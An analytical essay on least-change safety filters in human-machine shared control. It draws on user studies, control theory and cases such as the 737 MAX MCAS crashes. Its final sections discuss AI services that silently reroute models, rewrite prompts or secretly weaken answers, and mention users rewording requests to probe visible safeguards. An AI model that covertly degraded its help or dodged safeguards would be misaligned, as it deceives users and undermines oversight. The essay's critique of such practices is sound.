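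Oh and colleagues also compared their filter with unassisted driving. They conclude that it improves safety "without compromising human agency", because the sense of control did not differ significantly between the two groups. But a simple comparison of 29 people with 25 has at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if that difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation or more. The study could easily have missed a moderate loss in the sense of control, and the unassisted group did have the highest average rating. To show that the filter reduces drivers' sense of control little or not at all, the researchers would have needed to say in advance how large a loss would matter, and then show that the data rule out a loss of that size. The same caution applies to their claim that the filter is at least as robust as the last-resort one.

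It is also somewhat unclear what the drivers were rating. A car that slides wide in a corner is not "doing what I wanted", with or without a filter. An ordinary driver at racing speed probably slides often, so a filter that prevents slides could raise her rating even as it takes away some of her control. If these two effects roughly cancelled out, the averages would look much as they did. An expert who seldom slides would gain less from the filter, and its corrections might lower her rating more.

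### Sixty-six people in a maze

Chaubey and colleagues compared a least-change filter with no filter. Participants used a joystick to guide a small round robot past five rectangular obstacles to a series of goals, as fast as they could. The joystick set the robot's acceleration, so the robot kept some of its speed after the user let go. Anyone who hit an obstacle went back to the last goal they had reached. Each person completed the course with and without the filter, after two minutes of practice each time. Two groups did this in opposite orders.

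This filter is closer to the plain rule than the racing filter is. Its equivalent of $\gamma$ is 0, and it searches for the smallest change in any direction.

With the filter, participants felt safer and reported lower mental and physical demand, less effort and frustration, and more success, all significant at the 0.001 level. They also felt less rushed, but that difference was significant only at the 0.05 level and disappeared when the researchers analysed the two groups separately. Nobody using the filter hit an obstacle. People also finished significantly faster with it, even though the researchers counted only collision-free runs without the filter and left out the delays that crashes caused.

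Some of the extra speed came from people taking more risks. One participant reported moving slowly without the filter, always ready to stop, but wrote that with it, "I tend to choose more aggressive (and shorter) route". This makes sense and does no harm in a maze where the filter prevents every crash. On a road, a driver who relied on a filter in the same way would also take risks that its designer had left out of the failure set.

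The result for control is the most surprising. Participants agreed significantly more with the statement "The agent accurately followed my actions" when they had the filter. Taken literally, their ratings were wrong, because the robot sometimes departed from their joystick movements with the filter but followed them exactly without it.

Perhaps people judged whether the robot did what they meant it to do. More than three-quarters of them rarely used a joystick, and someone who pushes too hard towards a gap and hits the wall doesn't feel that the robot is following her. If the filter reduces that push and the robot gets through the gap, the filter has changed her command but helped her carry out her plan. This explanation would support the view that people care more about their plans than about individual movements. Alternatively, people who finished quickly without crashing may have given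 high marks to everything. Expectations may also have affected the ratings, because the questionnaire mentioned "the assistive controller" and the study, unlike the racing study, had no placebo condition. A single question isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

Whatever the explanation, people felt more in control in a condition where the machine departed from their commands more often. They could also feel this way about a filter whose design does not respect their autonomy. Suppose a powered wheelchair steered everyone along the route its designer thought best, so smoothly that most users never noticed. They might well agree that it followed their actions accurately. Their high ratings would reflect their experience, but would not establish who had chosen the route.

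Ratings can also be misleading about safety. In the user study for *Robot Trajectron V2*, participants gave one form of assistance a much lower safety score than direct control, although both led to about the same number of collisions.

Averages can also hide disagreement between people. When Guler and colleagues asked operators of a robot arm to rate several kinds of help, one group preferred no assistance and the other preferred blended control with a safety filter. Blended control scored better for control with the filter than without it. If each person has a claim to direct their own conduct, the satisfaction of most users is not a reason to override one who would rather work without help, though a designer who wants to sell one product may reasonably go by the average.

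### When the help stopped

Both studies contain weak signs that people came to rely on the filter. In the racing study, the two groups with filters had their fastest average lap times in the second session, while they had help. When the help stopped, they slowed and ended up slightly behind the unassisted group, whose times had improved from session to session. Oh and colleagues describe these differences as a tendency towards over-reliance, though none was significant.

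In the maze study, people who used the filter first took longer without it than people who started without it, even though the first group had already practised on the same course. Chaubey and colleagues say this suggests potential reliance, but they don't report a significance level. People who started without the filter showed no similar effect when they switched to using it.

Less practice at judging when to brake could also explain the result. By the end of the racing study, the unassisted group had driven without help for 20 minutes, and the other two groups for only 10. Lack of practice would be a milder problem than drivers who stop paying attention because they expect the car to save them, and it would need a different remedy. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by giving every group the same amount of unassisted practice, or by checking whether people with filters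 brake later and later as a session goes on. Ten minutes with a filter is also very short compared with the years someone might own a car.

Reliance would count against least-change filters because it could reduce the autonomy they are meant to respect. Autonomy, as defined here, includes a person's capacity to direct their own conduct, and on the road that capacity includes driving skill. A filter could change each of a driver's commands only slightly and still leave her less able to drive a car without one. How much this matters depends on whether she will ever need to drive without a filter. Someone with a permanent disability who always uses the same wheelchair may lose nothing by relying on its filter, while a learner who will later drive her parents' old car could lose a good deal. The racing results give some reason to look for this effect in longer studies, but they are too weak to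 show that it exists.

### Help that goes beyond safety

Neither study tested the least-change rule against a machine that tries to help people reach their goals. Participants used a filter that prevented failures and, at most, compared it with another filter that did the same. Their answers therefore can't show that people want a machine to interfere only for safety.

Some evidence suggests that people may like more help than safety requires. The method in *Robot Trajectron V2* predicts where the user wants to go and gives stronger help as the robot gets close to that goal or to a collision. It was the most popular method in its user study, with 19 votes, and participants rated it significantly higher for control than the least popular one. The study compared whole systems, so it doesn't show how much of this popularity came from the help towards goals. But the result is evidence against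 assuming that people always feel less in control when a machine does more than keep them safe.

A newer racing filter would make a direct test possible. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the least-change formula but requires the car both to avoid failure and to stay in states from which it can still overtake and then hold the lead. In 1,000 simulated races between small model cars, the new filter averaged 9.63 successful overtakes per race, against 1.00 for a filter that only avoided failure. The safety-only filter often left the car stuck behind a slower opponent. About 98% of races were collision-free with either filter.

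A program drove the cars in those races, and its job was to win, so the added constraint served that goal. A human driver may have other goals, such as staying behind a rival for a lap to learn how he takes the corners. If one of her commands would give up the chance to overtake, this filter would change it even though it was safe.

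## Least change at each step and over a whole course of action

The least-change formula minimizes the change to a person's present command without accounting for the corrections needed later. This stepwise filtering can change her commands more in total than a filter that makes a larger change to the first one.

### Three ways to stop before the wall

The car rolls towards the wall at 10 metres per second from 18 metres away. The stepwise filter brakes at 0.83 m/s² for one second, then has to brake at 5 m/s² for another 1.8 seconds to stop the car at the wall. A different filter could brake at a steady 2.78 m/s² from the start. The car would stop in the same place after 3.6 seconds, and the driver would never feel the brakes at full force.

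Cumulative deviation is the total change to a person's commands over a whole course of action. This driver never asks to brake, so all the braking counts as change. On the squared measure, each stretch of braking adds its rate squared times its duration. The total is about 47 for the stepwise filter and about 28 for the steady filter.

The last-resort filter brakes fully for one second. By then the car is slow enough to be safe, so the filter lets it roll for a second before braking fully again, and the car stops 3 metres short of the wall.

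| Filter | Summed squares | Summed absolute changes | Time spent braking (s) | Hardest braking (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise least-change | 47 | 10 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Steady braking | 28 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.78 |
| Last-resort | 50 | 10 | 2.0 | 5 |

Over the whole stop, the summed squares for the last-resort and stepwise filters differ by only about 7%, despite the large difference in the first second. The absolute changes sum to 10 in every row because each filter must remove the same 10 metres per second of speed. Measured by time spent braking, the last-resort filter interferes least and the steady filter most.

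The argument from respect doesn't clearly favour the steady filter, because an interference is more serious the longer it lasts. Squaring makes hard braking count for much more than gentle braking. That seems right for the driver's comfort, or for the lorry behind her, but it is less obvious that a hard stop violates her claim to drive the car more than longer, gentler braking does.

Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, found the same trade-off on a real drone. A program commanded the small drone to swing 1.5 metres to either side, and a filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres. With the stepwise filter, the drone repeatedly ran up to the limit and bounced back, swinging by about 16 centimetres. A filter that minimized the changes over ten commands reduced this swing to under 4 centimetres. It also cut the overall size of the corrections,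 and the largest single one, by about a third. But it corrected 194 of the 497 commands on average, compared with 76 for the stepwise filter. Planning ahead therefore more than doubled the interference if it is measured by counting interventions, as Tan and colleagues do.

### Putting a price on later corrections

To take later corrections into account, a filter needs an estimate of how much correction is still to come. The cost-to-go $C(x)$ is the smallest total change that will keep the machine safe from state $x$ onwards:

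$$C(x)=\min_{u}\Big\{\lVert u-\kappa(x)\rVert^{2}+C\big(f(x,u)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\kappa(x)$ is the command that will arrive when the machine is in state $x$, and the minimum is over safe actions only. The first term is the change made now, and the second is the smallest total change that can follow it.

For the car at 18 metres, the cost-to-go is about 25, which takes braking that begins at 3.7 m/s² and eases to zero over 5.4 seconds. The steady filter's total of 28 is slightly above this minimum. The stepwise filter's first second adds only 0.7 to the total, but it leaves the car in a state whose cost-to-go is about 46, so this very small correction nearly doubles the total that the driver will experience.

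Autenrieb and colleagues train a neural network to estimate the cost-to-go. For each action, their filter calculates the excess, which is how much the action adds to the lowest possible total:

$$r(x,u)=\lVert u-\kappa(x)\rVert^{2}+C\big(f(x,u)\big)-C(x)$$

The best action has an excess of zero. Braking at 0.83 m/s² in the car example has an excess of about 22. The filter then chooses the safe action that minimizes

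$$\lVert u-\kappa(x)\rVert^{2}+\lambda\,\big[r(x,u)\big]_{+}^{2}$$

where the plus sign means that a negative excess counts as zero. The first term keeps the action close to the present command, and the second penalizes actions that will prove expensive later. The safety constraint is as strict as in a stepwise filter with the same safe set. A badly trained network can therefore cause needless corrections, but it can't cause a crash if the model of the machine is right.

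The researchers tested the method on a simulated drone that had to fly about 14 metres past two spherical obstacles. The drone received a new command every 0.15 seconds for 13.5 seconds. They trained the network on 800 starting points, chose the filter's settings on another 40, and compared the methods on 100 more. The planner in the table uses no learned estimate and recalculates the next 15 actions at every step.

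| Method | Mean summed squares | Mean computing time per command (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Stepwise filter | 200.5 | 0.31 |
| Filter with learned cost-to-go | 101.3 | 3.31 |
| 15-step planner | 83.8 | 24.97 |

The learned filter had a lower total change than the stepwise one from every starting point. All the methods got the drone to its goal safely and were fast enough for this drone. At their slowest, the planner took 81 milliseconds per calculation and the learned filter took 38, both longer than the 33 milliseconds per command available to a racing filter that acts 30 times a second.

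In one run, the drone began at rest and its first command was safe. The stepwise filter let the command through, but the learned filter changed it. By the end, the learned filter's total was 93.6, compared with 218.0 for the stepwise filter, and the drone had cleared the obstacles by 22 centimetres instead of 6.

The lower total therefore depends partly on changing commands that are safe when the person gives them, which the first demand in the least-change rule forbids. At 20 metres from the wall, rolling on is safe, so the stepwise filter does nothing. A second later it must brake fully for two seconds, which brings the total to 50. Braking at 2.5 m/s² from the start would halve that total, but the filter would then be correcting a driver whose commands are still safe.

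The obstacles were in the same places in training and testing, so the 50% reduction may be smaller in new surroundings. Autenrieb and colleagues also say that their mathematical bound doesn't guarantee an improvement over the stepwise filter. A more important limitation for a rule about respecting people is that the drone's commands came from a simple formula, not a person. The formula pulled the drone towards the goal and damped its speed.

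Krstic (2021), in *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters*, calls stepwise filters optimal only "in a myopic sense" and offers a remedy that takes less computation. He shows that if nothing disturbs the machine, doubling every correction makes the filter optimal over all future time, without any need to forecast commands. But he starts with the doubled filter and then works out which objective it optimizes, and that objective rewards distance from danger as well as closeness to the command. A driver who wants the filter to intervene only when safety requires it has no reason to accept that objective. Limits on how fast the safety margin may shrink, such as $\gamma$ in the racing filter, are also a crude form of foresight. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, describe looser settings of these limits as "more myopic".

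Anyone who adds up corrections over time must also decide whether later ones count for less. In the drone experiment, Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gave each later change 85% of the weight of the one before it, so the tenth counted for less than a quarter of the first. Tan and colleagues don't discount later corrections, because that would let their assistant intervene more as a game went on. They seem right about the value of a correction, since one made in three seconds matters as much to a driver as one made now. But Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues use lower weights for a different reason, because forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. Later corrections should count for less on that ground, since they may never be needed.

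### Stopping short of the goal

Stepwise corrections can also bring a machine to a halt. Suppose a wheelchair user pushes the joystick straight ahead, asking for 1 metre per second, and the chair comes up against the middle of a cabinet 2 metres wide. The chair can't safely move forward. Stopping changes her command by 1 on the squared measure. Sliding sideways at half a metre per second changes it by 1.25, because it also adds sideways speed she didn't ask for. So the filter stops the chair and keeps it stopped for as long as she pushes, which adds 1 to the total every second. Sliding for two seconds would have added 2.5 and taken her to the edge of the cabinet (ignoring the width of the chair), where she could drive on uncorrected. If she pushes for more than 2.5 seconds, making the smallest change at each moment therefore produces a larger total than sliding would have.

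Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020), in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria*, show that a machine can stall even in a simple setting. They simulated a point that could move in any direction, with one round obstacle near its goal. From some starting positions, including one well off to the side, the point came to rest against the side of the obstacle facing away from the goal. A small nudge could not free it because, for each metre of distance, the controller pulled it back towards the line through the obstacle and the goal six times as strongly as it pulled it along that line. The researchers remove such stalls by rotating the pull near an obstacle so that the machine slides round it.

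Their controller pursues the goal and safety in one formula rather than filtering someone else's commands. Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, studied filters that make the smallest safe change to a separate program's commands. They prove that the unwanted resting points all lie on the boundary of the safe set, where the correction exactly cancels the movement the program would have produced. In the two-dimensional cases they analyse, an obstacle of limited size always creates at least one such point. Many of these points are harmless in practice because the slightest nudge frees the machine, but at others it stays stuck. For a given safe set, changing how fast the safety margin may shrink does not move the points, but changing how deviation is measured can, because it changes which safe action counts as the closest.

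Mestres and colleagues also found that a filtered machine can circle forever or drift away without limit, even when the program alone would have brought it to its goal. Choi and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the filter satisfies its safety constraint while a part of the machine's state that the constraint doesn't cover grows out of control.

Stalling matters less when a person is in control, because she can see that the chair has stopped and steer round the cabinet. It remains a serious problem for someone who can't see the obstacle, or who drives with a single switch and has few commands to choose from. But a designer can't simply make every chair slide round obstacles, because whether stopping is a failure depends on what the user was going to do next. If she was driving to the cabinet to get something out of it, a chair that carried her past it would be worse than one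 that stopped.

### Predicting what the person will do

The totals for the car assume that the driver would have kept her feet off the pedals all the way to the wall, but a person may correct her course unaided. The method of Autenrieb and colleagues similarly assumes a fixed and known $\kappa$ that gives the same command every time the machine is in the same state.

Suppose that after the first second the driver brakes fully with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. If she brakes, the filter has nothing more to correct. The expected summed squares are then

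$$\text{stepwise: }\;0.7+45.9\,(1-p)\qquad\text{steady: }\;7.7+20.1\,(1-p)$$

If she is unlikely to brake, the steady filter has the lower expected total. The two are equal when $p$ is about 0.73, and above that it is better to make the small correction and wait. With absolute changes instead of squares, waiting is better if there is any chance at all that she will brake. (The comparison is a little unfair to the steady filter. After its first second the car has room to spare, and the driver can avoid further correction by braking at only 2.78 m/s², which she is more likely to do than to brake fully at exactly the right moment.)

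At 20 metres, where the command is still safe, the break-even probability is 0.8. Suppose a designer finds that three-quarters of drivers brake fully a second later. The expected total is 12.5 for waiting and about 10.9 for braking at 2.5 m/s² straight away, so a filter that minimizes the expected total will brake for everyone. Three out of four drivers then receive a correction they did not need, to spare the fourth a harder one. A careful driver can reasonably object to losing some control because other people are careless, even though the average has improved.

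An accurate forecast for each individual would answer that objection, but *Robot Trajectron V2* gives three reasons why one is hard to make. People take different routes to the same goal. Their past affects what they do now, as when an earlier accident makes a driver more cautious. And their performance changes over time. The last two reasons conflict with a fixed $\kappa$, since the same person in the same state may give a different command tomorrow.

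Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues avoid the problem by simulating the program that controls the drone. They say this method is unsuitable for a human pilot, because nobody can simulate what she will do. Designers of systems for people have to use a substitute. *CARPAL* (2020), a study of driver assistance, notes that many existing methods assume a single future path for the driver or infer one from her present commands. It calls this insufficient for maneuvers such as turning and merging, and proposes that the system consider many possible paths and weigh its confidence in the forecast before intervening. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) trains its corrections against a stand-in for the human operator, which chooses actions by looking up similar situations in recorded data. A new operator with unusual habits may receive corrections suited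 to the people in the recordings.

Acting only on confident forecasts reduces mistakes, but it also means that the more predictable a person is, the less she controls directly. The system in *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) estimates how likely each possible intention is and divides control between the operator and the machine according to the entropy of that estimate. When nearly all the probability is on one intention, entropy is low and the machine takes more control. The operator may welcome this if the machine has identified her intention correctly and she wanted the help. But an estimate can have low entropy and still be wrong, because entropy measures only how concentrated the estimate is.

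Overriding someone because of a prediction does them some wrong even when the prediction is accurate. A passenger who pulls the handbrake 20 metres from a wall because the driver usually brakes too late may be right about her record, but he takes away her chance to do better this time and treats a guess about her next decision as if she had already made it. He also can't find out whether he was wrong. A filter that always brakes early has the same problem, because it never records what the driver would have done a second later, so its forecast may not improve when she does.

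A stepwise filter also relies on an assumption about the person. It ignores future corrections, which is equivalent to assuming that there won't be any. In the car example, this means setting $p$ to 1. The assumption is often wrong, but acting on it fits the premise that a competent person has a claim to direct her own conduct, because it gives her the benefit of the doubt until she commands something unsafe. If she does, the car has to brake harder than it would have if the filter had intervened earlier.

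Perhaps the person can do the planning herself. Oh and colleagues prove that a reinforcement learning program trained behind a least restrictive filter can eventually perform as well as the best program that obeys the safety constraint. By analogy, a driver who knew where the filter intervened could learn to slow down early, without a forecast from the machine. But the theorem is about the program's score at its task, and a program can reach the top score while still relying on constant corrections. The theorem also assumes far more practice than people get with emergencies. A wheelchair user who passes the same cabinet every day can learn how the filter behaves there, but most drivers will seldom roll towards a wall.

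How much planning ahead is acceptable depends on the setting. *Highly Parallelized Data-driven MPC for Minimal Intervention Shared Control* (2019) notes that people welcome some loss of control on roads, where lanes and other structure limit how a vehicle can move, but don't consistently accept it elsewhere. This structure also makes drivers easier to predict, so forecasts are likely to be most reliable on roads, where people object least to interventions based on them.

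A designer can also have the filter plan ahead only when the driver's command is already unsafe. At 18 metres from the wall, the filter could then brake at 2.78 m/s² instead of 0.83. This is more than safety requires in that second, but it spares the driver a harder stop later if she does nothing. At 20 metres it would not intervene, and she would have another second to notice the wall.

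## Changing commands silently or with notice

When a car rolls towards a wall at 10 metres per second from 18 metres away, a least-change filter takes 0.83 metres per second off its speed in the first second. That is about 3 kilometres an hour, and a driver who is watching the wall may not feel it. Suppose she then brakes as hard as she can and stops just in time. She will probably conclude that she can safely start braking that late, but without the filter she would already have been too close to the wall to stop.

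A last-resort filter would have braked six times as hard. It might have startled her, but she would have known that she had waited too long to brake. On the squared measure, the first filter changed her command by 0.7 and the last-resort filter by 25. A light coming on would not have changed either number, because a deviation measure does not depend on what the person knows.

### What a person loses by not knowing

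A secretary who thinks her employer's letter is too harsh could refuse to send it and say so. Or she could change "I will not renew the contract" to "I may not renew the contract" and post it without telling her employer. The edit changes far less than refusing to send the whole letter, but most employers would think it much worse. An employer who knows that the letter hasn't gone can argue, rewrite it or post it herself. After a silent edit, she doesn't know there is anything to correct, and the recipient has been given false hope in her name.

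A person who doesn't know that a filter has corrected her command can't object to the correction or adjust to it. A drone operator whose aircraft keeps drifting away from a mast may blame the wind and push harder towards the mast, which makes the filter correct her more. She also can't learn much from the result, because she mistakes the combined effect of her command and the filter for the effect of her command alone.

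Responsibility, in the sense of being able to give reasons for one's choices, also suffers. A driver who explains why she stopped where she did is giving reasons for a choice the filter partly made. After a crash, she might accept blame for a swerve the filter made.

The secretary's offence is arguably deception, which is a different wrong from interference, and a deviation measure was only meant to capture interference. But secrecy also makes interference last longer. A wheelchair user who knows that the software slows her chair near the kitchen door can ask someone to change the setting, but if she thinks the motor is weak, she will put up with the slower speed.

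Some silent changes wrong no one. If a wheelchair's software removes the tremor from its user's hand movements, it removes only movement she never chose. As long as she knows in general that it does this, a light that flickers at each correction is no use to her. A hidden change matters when knowing about it would have given the person reason to act or judge differently, which can be true of even a very small change.

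### Four kinds of notice

A designer can tell people about corrections at different moments, and the moment determines what they can do with the information.

| Notice | Example | What the person can do | What she still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | A page in the manual | Decline to use the machine, or allow for corrections in her plans | Knowledge of whether the filter is acting now |
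| At the time | A light, a sound or a force on the wheel | Object, change course or stop fighting the filter | Often, the reason for the correction |
| Afterwards | A log of corrections | Learn from them, complain about them or give an accurate account of what happened | Any chance to prevent them |
| On request | A status screen that she has to open | Any of the above, depending on when she asks | Any prompt to ask |

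When a person consents in advance to being corrected, a later correction can be part of what she decided. But her consent covers only the kinds of correction she knew about when she agreed, and it doesn't help her recognize one when it happens. Odysseus agreed in advance to be restrained, but he also knew when he was being restrained because he could feel the ropes.

A force on the wheel has an advantage over a light because it shows the driver the direction of the filter's correction without making her look away from the road. She can also push back if the force is weak enough. Notice on request is the weakest kind, because a person asks only if she already suspects something, and she is less likely to suspect a correction the smoother it is.

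For the same reason, deliberate notice is more important for least-change filters than for last-resort filters. Drivers can tell without a warning light that the car has just braked at full force, but they can easily miss a small, gradual correction. The least-change rule therefore tends to hide the filter's work even when the designer doesn't intend this.

### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they affected how it handled when its nose was very high. According to AirlineRatings, Boeing designed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX handle like earlier 737s in that situation. The software pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

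MCAS altered how the aircraft responded to pilots' commands, though it was not a least-change filter. If it worked properly, pilots would notice no difference from an older 737. Albright (2019) explains that Boeing wanted to avoid a new aircraft type certification and additional pilot training. The company left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta. AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019) explains that the MCAS software relied on a single sensor for the angle at which the aircraft met the air, and that the sensor's reading was wrong. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down. AirInsight describes the captain constantly commanding the nose up while the co-pilot tried to work out what was happening. Thirteen minutes after take-off, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

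Researchers use the term "automation surprise" when a machine does something its operator didn't expect and can't explain. Oh and colleagues worry that last-resort filters cause it by overriding people abruptly. The Lion Air crew faced a different problem. They didn't know that the system pushing the nose down existed, and they would not have learned of it from a gentler push.

Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. AP reports they found that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned. The investigators also criticized the airline. AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash* (2019) describes poor teamwork in the cockpit, a miscalibrated sensor that maintenance staff had missed, and incomplete records of problems on earlier flights. But the chief investigator, Soerjanto Tjahjono, told reporters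 that Lion Air's staff "were doing their job based on the information that they've been given" (The Phnom Penh Post).

The crash had causes other than secrecy. MCAS would have acted on the false reading whatever the pilots knew, and a second sensor might have prevented the sequence. But the pilots had to diagnose the fault while struggling to stay in the air, and knowing that MCAS existed would have given them somewhere to start. The incomplete records were also a failure to give notice afterwards, since a full account of the earlier problems might have kept the aircraft on the ground.

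The crash of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which killed 157 people, shows that advance notice can also fail. Boeing had already sent airlines instructions for dealing with the fault, but Ethiopian investigators concluded that repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, again caused by a false reading, were the most probable cause. Even pilots who know the instructions need enough time and physical control to follow them.

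### Whether a warning helps in an emergency

The best argument for changing commands silently comes from electronic stability control, a filter that most drivers have used without thinking about it. It brakes individual wheels when a car starts to spin or to slide straight on in a bend. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made it compulsory for new light vehicles in a 2007 rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays*. The agency estimated that the system would save 5,300 to 9,600 lives a year once all light vehicles had it.

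NHTSA also had to decide whether cars must tell drivers when the system intervenes. In an earlier test on a simulated wet road, it had given drivers a flashing light, a steady light, a sound or no signal during the intervention. Those with the flashing light typically glanced at the instrument panel twice, compared with once for those with a steady light or none. Their rates of losing control, leaving the road and colliding were not significantly different.

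Drivers who heard the sound left the road about twice as often as the others, and the difference was statistically significant for older drivers. They also looked at the instrument panel for about twice as long. Toyota, whose cars used a sound together with a flashing light, suggested that drivers who heard only a sound were looking for something to explain it. The study didn't test the combination, so it doesn't show whether drivers do any better with both.

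NHTSA decided neither to require notice nor to ban it, which seems reasonable given the thin evidence. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, complained that the part of the study NHTSA relied on had data from only 20 drivers. The agency replied that its samples were statistically valid, but with so few drivers, finding no significant difference between the lights and no signal doesn't rule out a moderate benefit or harm.

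The study also measured only how well drivers handled an immediate emergency. Consumers Union, a product-testing group, had supported warnings, arguing that they alert drivers to slippery roads and lead them to slow down. NHTSA agreed that it makes sense to tell a driver about a slick road while she is driving roughly straight, but it objected to drawing her eyes to the dashboard during a skid.

That is a good argument about when to give notice. A driver in a skid has no use for a report on what the brakes are doing, but she could use one ten seconds later, when she is deciding how fast to take the next bend. NHTSA was already studying whether to show the symbol immediately after an intervention instead of during it. Notice during the emergency is necessary for objecting or adjusting to a correction, which a driver in a skid can seldom do usefully, but not for learning from the correction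 or giving an honest account of it.

NHTSA required that drivers be notified when stability control fails or when they have turned it off, but not when it is acting. This makes sense for a system that people come to rely on, because a driver who wrongly believes it is working may take a bend too fast.

When alarms are too frequent, people stop paying attention to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. In the racing study, a light for every correction by the least-change filter would have been on for almost a third of the session. A buzzer would also have undone much of the smoothness the filter was built to provide. Public Citizen, a consumer group, warned NHTSA that annoying signals might lead drivers to turn stability control off.

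A designer can reduce the number of signals by grouping them. After a journey, the car could report that it had braked for the driver four times, all on the approach to the same junction. She would learn more from that than from four flashes. But a summary comes too late if the filter is wrong and still acting, as MCAS was, so the system should notify the person immediately when a long or repeated correction works against what they keep trying to do.

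### What the racing study leaves untested

The racing study can't show whether drivers prefer announced corrections, because both filters announced them with arrows on the screen. Horizontal arrows showed changes to steering, vertical arrows showed changes to throttle or brakes, and longer arrows meant larger changes. Oh and colleagues left out sound because it might distract drivers at high speed, a decision that fits NHTSA's results.

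d’Oleire Uquillas, in *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn’t Drive You Off the Track*, an article on a Princeton research blog, describes the filter as "quietly ensuring safety". Drivers may well have experienced it that way, but the version they rated put its corrections in front of them. The arrows might have raised their sense of control by explaining what the car was doing. They might equally have lowered it by reminding drivers that they weren't fully in charge.

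Removing the arrows for half the drivers would test this, but those drivers might feel more in control simply because they had stopped noticing the corrections. A better test of notice would be to ask drivers afterwards when the car had changed their commands, then have them drive without a filter to see what they had learned.

### Rewritten prompts and switched models

AI services change people's commands in ways that a deviation measure can miss. A user's command to a chatbot includes the model she selects as well as the words she types. If the service sends her message to a different model, she may get a very different answer even though her words haven't changed.

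When OpenAI offered its image generator DALL·E 3 to software developers in 2023, the service rewrote each prompt, partly for safety and partly to add detail, and returned the new wording with the picture. This gave developers notice after the change and let them compare the two versions. Someone using a developer's app could compare them only if the developer passed the new wording on.

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had first selected. OpenAI's reason was that reasoning models, which spend longer working through a problem before answering, followed its safety guidelines more consistently. The company did not say in the announcement whether it would tell users about the switch.

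Users noticed anyway, and many were angry. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded later that month with a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. He wrote that the system switched models one message at a time when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", and that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked". Notice was therefore available on request, but The Decoder reported that users got no notification when a switch happened. It also reported that one user's technical review had found the system rerouting harmless personal messages too. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, users also could not disable the switching.

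One reason for silence is that a person in distress who reads that her message has gone to a special safety model may feel judged or turned away, and may stop talking. But a small label naming the model that answered would have given no diagnosis, and it would have helped people whose messages the system had misclassified, who otherwise had to guess why ChatGPT's tone had changed.

A later OpenAI system makes this harder. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about signs of serious risk in a person's earlier conversations. OpenAI keeps these notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT can use them to answer a later request more cautiously or refuse part of it. In the company's own tests, the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contain errors. The announcement mentions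 no way for users to see their notes. Suppose a novelist asks for help with a suicide scene and the model records the character's thoughts as hers. She could easily correct the mistake, but only if she knew about it.

### Hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with hidden safeguards that limited the model's help with developing advanced language models, but it then abandoned the hidden approach. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original description from the system card, a long document about the model's safety. It said the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and would work through methods such as modifying the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. For risky requests about cybersecurity or biology, Fable 5 instead openly handed over to a weaker model.

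Anthropic estimated that the hidden limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that within hours of the release, researchers who usually side with Anthropic on safety joined those who object to its closed models in criticizing the limits. Critics complained that a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer without knowing it.

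The damage could spread well beyond those 3 requests. Suppose a researcher asks for code to test a new training method, and the safeguard weakens the code. She may conclude that the method doesn't work and drop it. Another researcher gets a poor answer only because the problem is hard, but has to wonder whether the safeguard weakened it. If a service reliably announces its changes, users who see no notice know that they got what they asked for.

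Anthropic had a serious reason for hiding the limits. "Visible safeguards can be probed," it said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Someone who sees each refusal can reword the request until one gets through, so a visible safeguard has to be robust, and building a robust one takes time. An invisible safeguard could cover a narrower range of requests and catch fewer innocent users by mistake.

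Anthropic faced almost exactly this choice between small hidden changes and larger announced ones. It first chose hidden changes, then called this "the wrong tradeoff", apologized and made flagged requests fall back visibly to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives as a result. The reversal doesn't prove that hidden changes are worse, since a company under public attack has other reasons to back down, but the critics did object to the secrecy even though the hidden version interfered with fewer people.

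The argument about probing is strongest where a successful workaround could lead to grave harm to others. A person trying to build a weapon has no claim to learn how a safeguard caught him. Even then, a service can admit that it has withheld something without revealing what triggered the decision. This still gives an attacker a little information with every attempt, but there are other ways to slow him down. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests that it refuses before producing any output, in order to disrupt coordinated attacks. (Innocent users whom the safeguard flags by mistake pay as well.)

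### What services now tell their users

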